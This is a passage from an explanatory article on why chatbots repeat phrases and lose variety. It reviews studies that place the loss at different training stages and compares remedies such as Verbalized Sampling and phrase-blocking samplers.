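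With no randomness, the trained model went back and forth repeatedly and reached the goal in only about 5% of tests. Choosing an exit at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. In a version whose training examples also included some wrong exits, a temperature of 1 helped the model leave loops and raised the success rate to about 72%. The model still hadn't learned the route, and its walks were 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

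A real model behaved similarly on a competition problem, where it kept restating an easy fact about how to sort pairs of letters and made no progress. Its larger teacher model made substantial progress when it continued from the point just before the loop.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, tested many models on 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. They counted repeated digits separately from repeated sentences:

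| | Repeated sentences | Repeated digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.8% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (reasoning on) | 0.3% | 4.4% |

Among the open models, loops of digits were about as common in base models as in reasoning models, while loops of sentences occurred mostly in reasoning models. The models often repeated the same few ideas in different words before they began to repeat the exact words. The repetition usually began when a model could neither solve the problem nor stop, and kept starting again with words such as "But" and "Wait".

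Pipis and colleagues found that larger models looped less, while Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and size. The results may differ because the second study mixed model families. In that study, the total looping rate for the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 62% to 50% as size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters, while the rate for the Qwen3 reasoning models stayed near 30% over a similar range.

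Models can repeat actions as well as words. According to Wu and colleagues, Xiaomi reported in September 2026 that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro was repeating tool calls, its instructions to outside programs such as a search engine. Xiaomi counted a response as repetitive if it called the same tool more than once with the same inputs. Three days after the model's release, the company replaced it with a less repetitive version under the same name. Xiaomi didn't measure catchphrases, so this case isn't evidence about the model's prose.

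Self-reinforcement explains loops well, and it could also make a phrase recur within one long conversation. If a chatbot has opened three replies with "Great question!", those replies are part of the context for the fourth. But a new conversation starts without them, so self-reinforcement can't explain why thousands of users get the same opening in the chatbot's first reply.

### When the request contains nothing specific

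A short request may give a chatbot nothing specific to write about. If a landlord types "Write a reference for my former lodger", the model has no information about whether the lodger paid on time, looked after the garden or was noisy at night. It can ask for details, make them up, or call the lodger reliable and pleasant, which is vague but more honest than making details up.

The evidence that adding detail to a request makes answers more specific is mostly informal, though people often advise it. In TWiT's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), for example, the podcast's presenter, Mikah Sargent, asked GPT-6 in five fresh chats for a short text cancelling dinner with a friend called Sam. All five replies apologised and cancelled, but none gave a reason or suggested a particular day to meet instead. Two worded the cancellation identically.

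Sargent then added that work had run late and that Thursday was possible, and asked for a warm, casual tone. All three new replies included the reason and the day. After Sargent added two examples of a shorter texting style, the next three replies imitated it, and two of them were identical: "Work ran late. Can't do dinner tonight. Sorry. Thursday instead."

The extra detail fixed the vagueness but not the repetition. A detailed request rules out many replies and may leave one obvious choice, which could explain the repetition. Identical replies also matter less here, since Sam will receive only one of them. However, the demonstration is tiny, and Sargent supplied the specific facts that appeared in the replies, so it doesn't show that context helps a chatbot add useful facts of its own. In the research on business advice, detailed descriptions of a company seem to have changed the recommendations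 only a little.

A better test would ask the same question with no background, two relevant facts or six relevant facts. Another version would add six irrelevant facts, to check whether prompt length alone has an effect. Judges would count only correct, relevant claims that the prompt didn't already contain. For the seedlings that had grown tall and pale, for example, they would count the claim that the plants lacked light but not the claim that they were pale.

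The seedling question also shows that the user isn't always to blame. The user described the symptoms well enough for a gardener to name a likely cause, so the request didn't lack the necessary information. Thin requests can't explain the lighthouse keepers either. "Write a story" leaves everything open, so a model could choose a different setting each time, but the models kept returning to the same specific detail, a lighthouse.

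### Predictors that aren't chatbots also lose variety

Missing information has a similar effect on ordinary statistical methods. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a survey from Taiwan's 2024 election to test how well language models predict people's opinions. Each model received a person's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, then predicted their answers to 14 others. The team ran the same test on a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees and doesn't generate text.

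They measured lost variety by dividing the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the real answers do, and a lower ratio means they vary less. The three language models scored 0.67, 0.84 and 0.85. The random forest scored 0.72, so it lost more variety than two of the three language models.

Some narrowing is expected from any method that makes a single best guess. Suppose a predictor gives each person the average answer of everyone with the same background information. If that information explains a share $R^2$ of the variance in the real answers, then

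$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{predicted}}}{\sigma_{\text{real}}} = \sqrt{R^2}$$

The ratio is 0.71 when the information explains half of the variance and 0.32 when it explains a tenth. The less information a method has, the more similar its predictions are for different people. The formula is only a guide to the study's methods, because they chose particular answers instead of averages.

The survey results support the same conclusion. Logistic regression, a simpler method, received only the demographic details and scored 0.38, far below the random forest, which also had the 28 answers. But the two methods also use different algorithms, so the comparison can't show how much the extra answers contributed. The language models had the advantage of prompts that included the distribution of answers in the whole population, which may have helped them produce a realistic spread.

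More varied answers didn't always mean better predictions. On a question about Taiwan's independence or unification with China, two of the three language models gave more varied answers than real people. On average, the three models were right only 23% of the time, compared with 56% for the random forest.

Ku and colleagues conclude that the narrowing comes from the task as well as from language models. This seems right for a task that asks for one person's likely opinion, but a request for a metaphor has no single correct answer to guess. If a model sampled from accurate probabilities, 50 answers would be about as varied as the metaphors people write in the same context. The survey study helps explain why predictions are uniform when information is missing, but it doesn't explain why a chatbot would treat an open request as a search for the best guess.

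### Whether people simply read too much of it

An OpenAI employee known online as roon argued in 2026 that chatbots' style is acceptable but grates because people read so much of it. A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. Someone who reads twenty 300-word chatbot answers a day reads about 2.2 million words a year. Someone who writes an 800-word weekly column publishes about 42,000. If both the chatbot and the columnist use a favourite phrase once every 10,000 words, a reader will see it about 219 times a year from the chatbot and 4 times from the columnist.

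The comparisons behind lists of overused words also put a single model at a disadvantage, because they usually set it against many human writers, whose individual habits average out. Suppose that 1,000 writers have each written the same number of articles, and that one of them uses a certain phrase in half of their own articles while nobody else uses it. The phrase then appears in 0.05% of the collection, so that writer uses it 1,000 times as often as the average, a higher ratio than most of those quoted for chatbots.

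Exposure can't explain everything, though, because some habits are obvious from very little reading. About half of the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected from models mentioned a lighthouse, so someone who picked two at random would have about a one in four chance of finding a lighthouse in both. Exposure also doesn't explain why vague answers are unhelpful, since "Many factors can affect how a young plant develops" is just as unhelpful to someone who has never used a chatbot.

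Critics of roon's argument replied that good writers stay fresh, since someone can read several books by the same novelist and recognise the style without tiring of it. This is a fair objection if quantity alone is supposed to cause the problem. But good novelists set an unusually high standard, and they choose their subjects and revise for months. Much of a chatbot's work is closer to answering customers' emails all day, and few people have read thousands of emails from the same person while paying attention to the prose.

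A fair comparison would need one human author and one model to answer the same several hundred requests, at similar lengths and for the same kind of reader. Readers would see equal numbers of texts from each, without knowing which was which, and rate their irritation as they read. If roon is right, irritation should grow about as fast with the human author as with the model. The researchers should also use separate sets of texts to find each writer's habits and to count them, as Wu and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, some phrases would look like habits only because they happened to be common in the first set.

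Memory would be the hardest thing to match. An author who has just compared time to a river will remember it and probably try something else, while a chatbot in a new conversation usually has no record of what it told the last person. The test could give the model its earlier answers, or leave weeks between the author's tasks so that the author forgets some of the earlier wording. Running both versions would show how much of the author's variety comes from remembering earlier work.

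## Whether variety is lost before or during preference tuning

The rival explanations place the loss of variety at different stages of training. If raters or the optimiser cause it, base models should give varied answers and most of the loss should occur during preference tuning. If the pretraining text or next-word prediction causes it, base models should already give similar answers. If the example answers cause it, the loss should occur during supervised fine-tuning.

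It is hard to test whether variety is lost before or during preference tuning, because a base model continues text instead of answering. If asked for a metaphor, it may write a list of homework questions, and a measure that doesn't exclude irrelevant output would count that as variety. Researchers can show the base model some examples or start the answer for it, but either method also influences what it writes.

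### Early comparisons

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared the stages of training in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) cites this study for the finding that supervised fine-tuning reduces variety less than reinforcement learning from human feedback does. This fits the view that raters and optimisation reduce variety. However, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the study found the loss in summaries but no meaningful difference in instruction following.

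Other studies also place the loss of variety at different stages for different tasks. O'Mahony and colleagues measured variety after each step of training in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024). Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite that work as attributing the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. On reasoning problems, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) found that the loss came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. A model's single attempts improved at that stage, but the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed fell rapidly, and reinforcement learning did not restore it.

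Two studies from 2025 compared finished assistants with less heavily trained versions. According to *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026), West and Potts found that base models did better on tasks that call for unpredictable answers. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested whether ten open models could reproduce the differences between people on two tasks. People had chosen one of 88 colour chips for words such as "chalk" and "obligation" in the first task, and had judged, for example, whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin in the second.

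The preference-tuned versions were usually no more varied than their counterparts, although some Gemma models were an exception in the colour task. No model, with or without preference tuning, matched the variety of human colour choices. In the animal task and a similar one about politicians, the only models to match human variety were a few without preference tuning. Some variety therefore seems to be lost before preference tuning, and more during it.

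### Checking a widely cited figure

More recent figures, from *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), support a weaker conclusion than the summary of them in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), which seems to attribute the loss of variety to preference tuning. According to that summary, supervised fine-tuning preserves variety and DPO reduces it, after which 40% to 79% of questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, produce a single cluster of meaning.

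The 40% and 79% figures both describe one finished assistant, Qwen3-14B, so they can't show which training stage caused the sameness. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions and cut each answer off at 40 tokens. Liu got the 40% by grouping answers that share enough pairs of adjacent letters, which compares spelling more than meaning, and the 79% by comparing embeddings.

Both figures depend heavily on the settings. On 50 of the questions, the letter-pair figure fell from 32% to 8% when answers could run to 200 tokens. In a test of another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the embedding figure fell from 78% to 14% when the similarity needed to group two answers rose from 0.85 to 0.90. Liu also reports that the letter-pair figure rose from 28% to 55% as the similarity threshold went from 0.3 to 0.5, which looks wrong because a stricter threshold should group fewer answers together.

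Sameness isn't always a fault on these questions, either. When Liu asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, all ten answers correctly explained that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly.

The evidence about stages comes from two other series of models, each tested on 200 questions:

| | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr: questions with one cluster | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
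| Zephyr: average clusters per ten answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3: questions with one cluster | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Tulu 3: average clusters per ten answers | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Liu concludes from the first row that DPO is the main cause, but the percentages in that row represent few questions, since 1.5% of 200 is 3 and 4.0% is 8. The average number of clusters uses all the questions, and in Zephyr it fell by about 0.6 after supervised fine-tuning and by about the same amount after DPO. In Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning reduced variety slightly, and the later training, which also included reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, restored more than half of what was lost.

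Liu's separate measurement of Zephyr's uncertainty about each next token is better evidence against DPO. That uncertainty fell from 1.175 to 1.055 with supervised fine-tuning and then to 0.776 with DPO, so about 70% of the drop came with DPO. Yet DPO reduced the number of distinct answers no more than supervised fine-tuning had.

### Different routes from the same base model

Karouzos and colleagues could follow the stages more closely because the Allen Institute for AI released the intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. Several lines of models start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The "Think" models are trained to reason at length before answering, the "Instruct" models are trained to answer directly, and the "RL-Zero" models are trained without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The team drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, from mathematics to stories, and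 measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings, leaving out any written reasoning.

The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

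The Think and Instruct lines end up about equally narrow, but they lose their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link this difference to the example answers used in training. Think learned from about 2.3 million answers written by only two reasoning models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. However, the two lines aren't independent, because Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the model produced by Think's supervised fine-tuning. Training on the broader examples then recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety, so the −38 in the table reflects a large loss followed by a partial recovery.

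DPO may have done little to Think because little variety was left to lose. The same problem affects *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), which started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already an assistant model. It found that preference tuning didn't reduce the number of answers that differed in ways relevant to the task, and sometimes increased it. Still, it used a $\beta$ of 0.01 for DPO and 0.001 for reinforcement learning, values at which the formula for preference tuning can predict near-total collapse, and the training runs evidently stopped well short of that.

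The RL-Zero models show that reinforcement learning can leave most of a base model's variety intact. This doesn't rule out raters' preferences as a cause of lost variety, because the RL-Zero models were rewarded largely for tasks such as mathematics and code, and never for good stories. In comparisons judged by another model, their stories did no better than the base model's, while stories from Think and Instruct beat the base model's more than 97% of the time.

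Some of the variety was lost because the models made fewer mistakes, which is an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on HumanEval, a programming test, but about 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Stories have no wrong answers to remove, and the variety in 16 samples fell from the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories to about 2.6.

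The wording of the stories became more varied even as their meanings became more alike. For Think, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model's low wording score may partly reflect loops, but the assistant could clearly tell much the same story in different words. This could explain why studies of the same models disagree. Tulu 3 was almost as varied as its base model on Liu's letter-pair measure, whereas Fortier and colleagues found its answers to open-ended questions strikingly similar when they compared embeddings.

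### Narrow answers from a base model

Fortier and colleagues put the 100 open questions from *Artificial Hivemind* to versions of Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 from successive training stages, collecting 50 answers to each. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between answers to the same question was already above 0.7 for most questions, and later stages raised it only modestly. *The One-Word Census* found the same pattern in one-word answers. Largely the same questions had the most uniform answers from one stage to the next.

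This left open whether supervised fine-tuning had created the sameness or only exposed it. To test this, the team trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors was about the test's five subjects, and none used the comparisons that the model later favoured. The trained model still had a preferred comparison for four of the five subjects, such as a river for time.

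Fortier and colleagues then added a single metaphor for each subject, with the same instruction as in the test. When the metaphor made a comparison the model already favoured, 48% to 92% of the model's answers made it too. When the metaphor was implausible, such as "Time is a sandwich", the model didn't use it and kept writing about rivers. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning can reveal and amplify sameness but can't introduce it.

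The implausible metaphor for time did take hold once the training data contained five to seven copies of it, so that claim is too strong. Real fine-tuning sets are far larger and can repeat an idea many times, as OLMo's later training data did with "Elara", so a model could well learn a rare name from them. The experiment is better evidence that a model can produce a common comparison, such as time as a river, without learning it from the fine-tuning data.

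The team also tested base models with no further training. Llama 3.1 completed the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" with anything from a rubber band to a worm. When the words "Sure! Happy to help." came before the opening, 87% of its completions used a river. With the same words added, OLMo 3 called time a thief in 85% of completions, and Qwen3 did so in 76%.

A base model's output can therefore be varied or narrow depending on four words in the prompt. The model may have learned to use familiar metaphors from people who write helpful explanations, since they tend to use them. Or recent pretraining text may contain so many chatbot conversations that the opening leads the model to imitate a chatbot. Fortier and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge. Repeating the test on a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT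 would help distinguish these explanations.

Chat templates, the fixed markers that chatbot software puts around each turn of a conversation, raise a related problem. According to Fortier and colleagues, *The Price of Format* (Yun and others, 2025) reported that structured templates themselves reduce variety. A study that uses a template for the assistant and plain text for the base model could therefore mistake an effect of the format for an effect of training.

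Format doesn't fully explain the loss of variety, however. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning, the final answers were almost as uniform as before, and accuracy fell by as much as 32 percentage points on some tasks.

### Models that are too varied

All these comparisons use the base model as the standard, but a base model may be more varied than people are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with people instead, using the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If a source gives answer $a$ with probability $p(a)$, that chance is

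$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

The collision ratio $R$ is the probability that two of a model's answers match, divided by the probability that two people's answers match. If 50% of people choose tea, 30% coffee and 20% water, two people's answers match with probability $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$. A model that answers tea 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time gives matching answers with probability 0.815, so $R$ is about 2.1 and its answers vary too little. A model that chooses evenly among the three has an $R$ of about 0.88, and its answers vary too much.

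The ratio doesn't measure which answers are popular. A model that chose water 50% of the time, coffee 30% and tea 20% would have a perfect ratio of 1 even though it reversed people's order of preference.

The researchers tested four small models on three large opinion surveys, and three were too narrow, with typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. On programming problems, where they measured the similarity of program structures, the typical ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models were more varied than human programmers, and both Gemma models were less varied. The paper calls these "base models", but all four had already had instruction training, so the results show that assistants aren't always too narrow, but not what happened at each earlier stage of training.

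Supervised fine-tuning on human answers then moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. With only a few examples, it made one model much narrower on the surveys, raising its ratio to 2.22 on one of them. After about 3,000 examples, every model's typical ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. So supervised fine-tuning doesn't necessarily narrow a model, and with enough human answers it can restore a human level of variety.

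The paper also proves that accurate imitation limits how far a model's variety can be from the human level. If $p$ is the human distribution and $q$ the model's, then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

With a divergence of 0.01, the chances of a match can differ by at most 0.1. This limit is useful for a survey question with a handful of options, but it soon becomes uninformative for longer text because the divergence adds up over the tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 100-token answer has a divergence of 1, which raises the limit to 1, and no two probabilities can differ by more than that.

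### A mistaken attribution

The correction to *Mysteries of mode collapse* acknowledges that OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, not with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model often gave 97 when asked for a random number up to 100. In *rlhf does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, other researchers at Conjecture tried the same prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts, they didn't find the base model consistently more varied than the two trained models.

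These tests examined the probabilities of a single number, so they are weak evidence about prose. One commenter found text-davinci-003 far more limited than text-davinci-002 at writing poetry, and pointed out that a set of stories can vary at every word and still all end with a wedding party. The researchers called their results early, and added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave an example of the same kind of training making a model overconfident.

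The correction also reveals a weakness in any argument that infers the cause of lost variety from the training stage at which it occurs. Text-davinci-002 learned from people's ratings during supervised fine-tuning, because the ratings determined which samples it was trained to imitate. Ratings can also influence a model through its teacher. Olmo's Instruct line learned partly from answers by GPT-4, which had itself been through preference tuning. If raters' tastes had narrowed GPT-4's answers, Olmo would pick up the narrowness during supervised fine-tuning, before its own preference tuning. Raters' tastes could therefore still be the cause of a loss during supervised fine-tuning, although changing only the student model's preference tuning would come too late to prevent it.

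A controlled experiment suggests that one-sided training data matter more than the choice of method. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one kind of answer to everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback all made that kind of answer dominant, including on topics absent from the training. The study tested values in multiple-choice questions, so it can't show that phrases behave the same way.

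### Measuring vagueness at each stage

These studies measure variety, and a model can lose variety without becoming vague. For example, ten identical answers about a worn sprocket would still be specific. A loss of variety at one stage of training is therefore not evidence that vagueness began there.

The Olmo 3 models would suit a direct test. Researchers could write several hundred questions with enough detail for an expert to give a specific answer, like the one about the tall, pale seedlings. Experts and every version of the model would answer them at about the same length. All versions would need the same plain-text format, with a few example exchanges to help the base model. A second run would use different examples in case the first set had influenced the style.

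Judges would count the correct, relevant new claims in each answer, as in the test proposed for thin requests, and record false claims separately. A second group would see each answer with its subject's name removed and try to match it to one of ten similar questions, on topics such as yellow leaves or split stems. They could easily match a specific answer but would have to guess if the answer was vague.

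If the vagueness comes from reward models that score vague text higher, answers should stay specific through supervised fine-tuning and become vaguer with preference tuning. If it comes from web text, the base model should already be much vaguer than the experts. However, a small base model may be vague only because it hasn't learned the answer. Dierking and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by testing separately whether a model could identify the answer it had failed to give. Here, each version of the model could choose the most likely cause from a list. A version that picks "too little light" but writes that many factors affect young plants has learned the answer and left it out.

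## What happens when a suspected cause is removed

Several causes can act at the same stage of training, so another way to tell them apart is to remove one and see whether the habit goes away. But many remedies reduce a habit without removing its cause. Tying a pale seedling to a stick keeps it upright but doesn't test whether it lacked light, as moving the lamp closer would.

Most remedies for repetition do not remove a suspected cause, but two come closer to doing so. In one, researchers retrained reward models against vague answers but did not use them to train a chatbot. In the other, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins, but it made other changes too.

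### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who blame typicality bias, also propose Verbalized Sampling, a way around it that needs no training. Before the usual request, such as "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user adds "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities." In the paper's illustration, five separate plain requests all produce the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. The longer request produces five different jokes in one reply, including one that calls sad coffee "Depresso" (stated probability 0.10) and one that describes cold brew as coffee that took a gap year (0.07).

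The method works even on a model that always gives its most likely response. Such a model answers a request for one joke with the most familiar joke, but it answers a request for five with a list of different jokes, because people who write lists of jokes seldom repeat one. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities does more than asking for a list, because it leads the model to approximate the range of answers it learned in pretraining.

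In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as plain requests did, and it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%, so the extra variety didn't reduce quality. More capable models tended to gain more. Users can also get less obvious answers by asking for ones below a chosen probability, such as 0.05. Very long lists lower the quality of the answers.

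These results show that much of the variety survives later training but that a plain request does not bring it out. This counts against the simplest version of the training-text explanation, in which a model repeats one joke because it has learned only one. The missing third of the variety may be lost, or a better prompt might recover it.

However, the results don't favour typicality bias over the rival explanations. The method needs only a model that gives its most likely response, whether raters, the optimiser or the example answers caused this. It also keeps the model's earlier answers in the text it is continuing, which separate requests don't. Verbalized Sampling could therefore work just as well if raters had no preference for familiar text. To test typicality bias, researchers would have to correct the ratings for it and train a model on them.

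### Models that can describe a range of answers but not produce it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) also reports this gap between one reply and many, in a much simpler task. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and repeated the request in 200 separate calls. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

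The team measured the error with the total variation distance. If $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$ that the instructions asked for and $q_i$ is the share the model gave, the distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The distance between the model's answers and the target distribution is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have no answers in common. Answering A every time, when the target is 70% A and 30% B, gives a distance of 0.3. Across five tasks, eight ways of asking for one answer at a time gave average distances between 0.43 and 0.52, including one with an instruction to reason step by step and another with a warning about the model's bias. When the model had to describe the whole distribution in a single reply, the average distance was 0.03.

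Raising the temperature can't fix this. On some tasks the top token's score was 14 points above the next one's, which makes it about 1.2 million times as likely at a temperature of 1. At 2, the highest setting OpenAI allows, the model would still produce the top token about 99.9% of the time. A 70–30 split between the two tokens would require a temperature of about 17.

The model's success at describing is less impressive because the instructions contained the percentages, which it could copy. A test on 100 questions from American opinion surveys is more convincing, since the model had to supply the percentages itself. In one version, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, using the age, education, party and other details the team provided for each person. The distance from the real survey results was 0.46. In the other version, the team described no people and asked only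 for the percentage who would choose each option, and the distance fell to 0.22. The second version did better with less information, so a lack of information in the request can't explain why the first did so badly.

Shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls reduced the first method's error by 21%. The added variety comes from the changed prompts, and the model still tends to give the same answer when the prompt is exactly the same.

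Jang and colleagues treat their describing prompt as the same kind of method as Verbalized Sampling, and the two performed about equally well on the survey questions. In the simpler tasks, asking for a list of examples worked as well as asking for probabilities. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the list itself, although that test did not include jokes or stories.

The study also found that the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B was further from the targets than its base version by an average of 0.26, even though its developer describes the later training as supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback. In OLMo-2, the average distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Further pretraining, mostly on code, did no harm to a Qwen model, so additional training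 alone isn't enough to cause the problem.

The team then applied varying amounts of the changes that later training had made to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. They kept the prompt the same, which rules out the chat template as the cause. The error grew as they applied more of the change. For Qwen2.5, it rose from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 when they increased the change by a quarter. OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning alone had a similar effect.

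This comes much closer to removing the suspected cause. It shows that later training causes a large part of the failure, and that preference tuning can make the failure worse but isn't necessary for it. Scaling all the changes together can't show which examples or ratings were responsible. The base models weren't reliable either, since all three missed both of the more complicated targets by a wide margin.

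### Blocking a phrase or training it out

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, tackled stock phrases one at a time. Their software has a model write 2,000 stories, then compares how often each word and short phrase appears in those stories and in human text. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do, partly because people hardly ever use that name. "Heart hammered ribs", a longer phrase with its small words removed by the software, was 1,192 times as common as in human text.

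The simplest way to block a phrase is to forbid its first token, but this can also block harmless words. If the model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", forbidding the first token blocks every other word that begins with it. The Antislop sampler waits until the whole phrase has appeared. It then goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of the first token and draws again. The new probability, before the software rescales them all to add up to one, is

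$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

where $s$ runs from 0, which has no effect, to 1, which blocks the phrase almost completely. At $s = 0.1$ the probability falls to a tenth of its old value. A token that had a 90% chance then has about a 47% chance, while one that had a 99.9% chance still has about 99%. That is how "tapestry" can survive in an essay about tapestries and become rarer everywhere else.

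A second method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), changes the model itself. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the token that began the unwanted phrase and several reasonable alternatives. If a story has reached "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, training lowers the score of "Elara", raises the scores of alternatives such as "Nadia" and "Freya", and keeps the scores of all other tokens close to what they were.

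The team tested four methods on Gemma 3 12B with lists of 2,000 to 8,000 phrases. GPT-5 scored the quality of the writing out of 100.

| Method | Reduction in listed phrases | Effect on writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Antislop sampler | 100% | slightly better |
| FTPO | 83–92% | within 1% of the original |
| DPO | 80–82% | 6 to 15 points worse |
| Forbidding first tokens | not compared here | down to 28 out of 100 with 8,000 phrases |

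The sampler's drawback is speed. Going back so often slowed the software by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list.

Blocking a phrase completely doesn't show where it came from, because the sampler leaves the model unchanged. But if stock phrases were common because they made stories better, removing thousands of them should have lowered the quality scores, and it didn't. This fits the view that training can magnify a preference too small to matter. However, GPT-5, the judge, was told to penalise repetition, so its scores may not match the preferences of the people whose ratings shaped the model.

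The comparison with DPO also suggests that the same preferences can do very different amounts of damage depending on the optimiser. Both methods learned from the same pairs, in which the stock phrase was always the rejected option, yet FTPO kept the vocabulary at 95% to 102% of its original variety while DPO reduced it. The comparison wasn't quite even, since FTPO raised several alternatives at each step and DPO only one. DPO also had to push down tokens that the model strongly favoured, which is harder than most preference tuning.

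### What replaces a banned name

Paech and colleagues counted the phrases on their lists, so a new favourite that wasn't on a list wouldn't have affected the result. Mozo Quesada and colleagues looked for such replacements among the names of fictional characters. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each built around five simple pictures or a list of what the pictures showed. Their main measure is the chance that two characters, drawn at random from all of one model's stories under one method, have the same name:

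$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of characters with name $i$, and $N$ is the number of named characters. If 20 of 100 characters are called Elara and the rest have different names, the chance is about 3.8%. If, after a ban on "Elara", 10 of those 20 are called Hemlock and the other 10 have unique names, the chance falls to about 0.9%.

The measure can be split into matches between a model's old favourites and matches between all other names. Every column of the table except the last gives averages for 19 models. The last column covers all 20 and shows the share of characters in English stories whose first name appears in official American records.

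| Method | Matches from old favourites | Matches from other names | Real first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 7.0% | about 0.3% | 52% |
| List of 20 banned names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Second model reviews the names | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Several sets of names, with a running count | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

When given a list of banned names, models did start to repeat other names. Gemma called 44 characters Hemlock. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters before, called 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and became more repetitive. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this shift the balloon effect and describe the new names as just as heavily concentrated, but their averages show a weaker effect. Matches from names not on the list rose to more than four times their earlier level, yet total matches still fell by more than three quarters. The bigger drawback was that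 the names became stranger.

Simply asking for names that weren't clichéd didn't help. The average rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance.

The team also tested a version of Gemma trained with Antislop's FTPO. They report that the suppressed names stayed rare, but other names again became common instead. When the team also gave this model a list of banned names, its most common name became Fitzwilliam. The training carried over to sentence openings in English, halving their repetition, but the most common Spanish opening was as frequent as before.

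The new favourites that appear after a ban are some of the best evidence on cause in this group of studies. Raters are very unlikely to have taught Llama to prefer the name Zorvath. If they had only taught models to prefer particular words, banning those words should have left a normal spread of names. If optimisation sharpens all the probabilities, however, banning one favourite should produce another. In the earlier example with flowers, a sharpened model that may not say "rose" would say "tulip" about 94% of the time, compared with 60% for the base model. GPT-4o behaved somewhat like this when Jang and colleagues told it not to pick the number 42, choosing 37 in 52% of calls.

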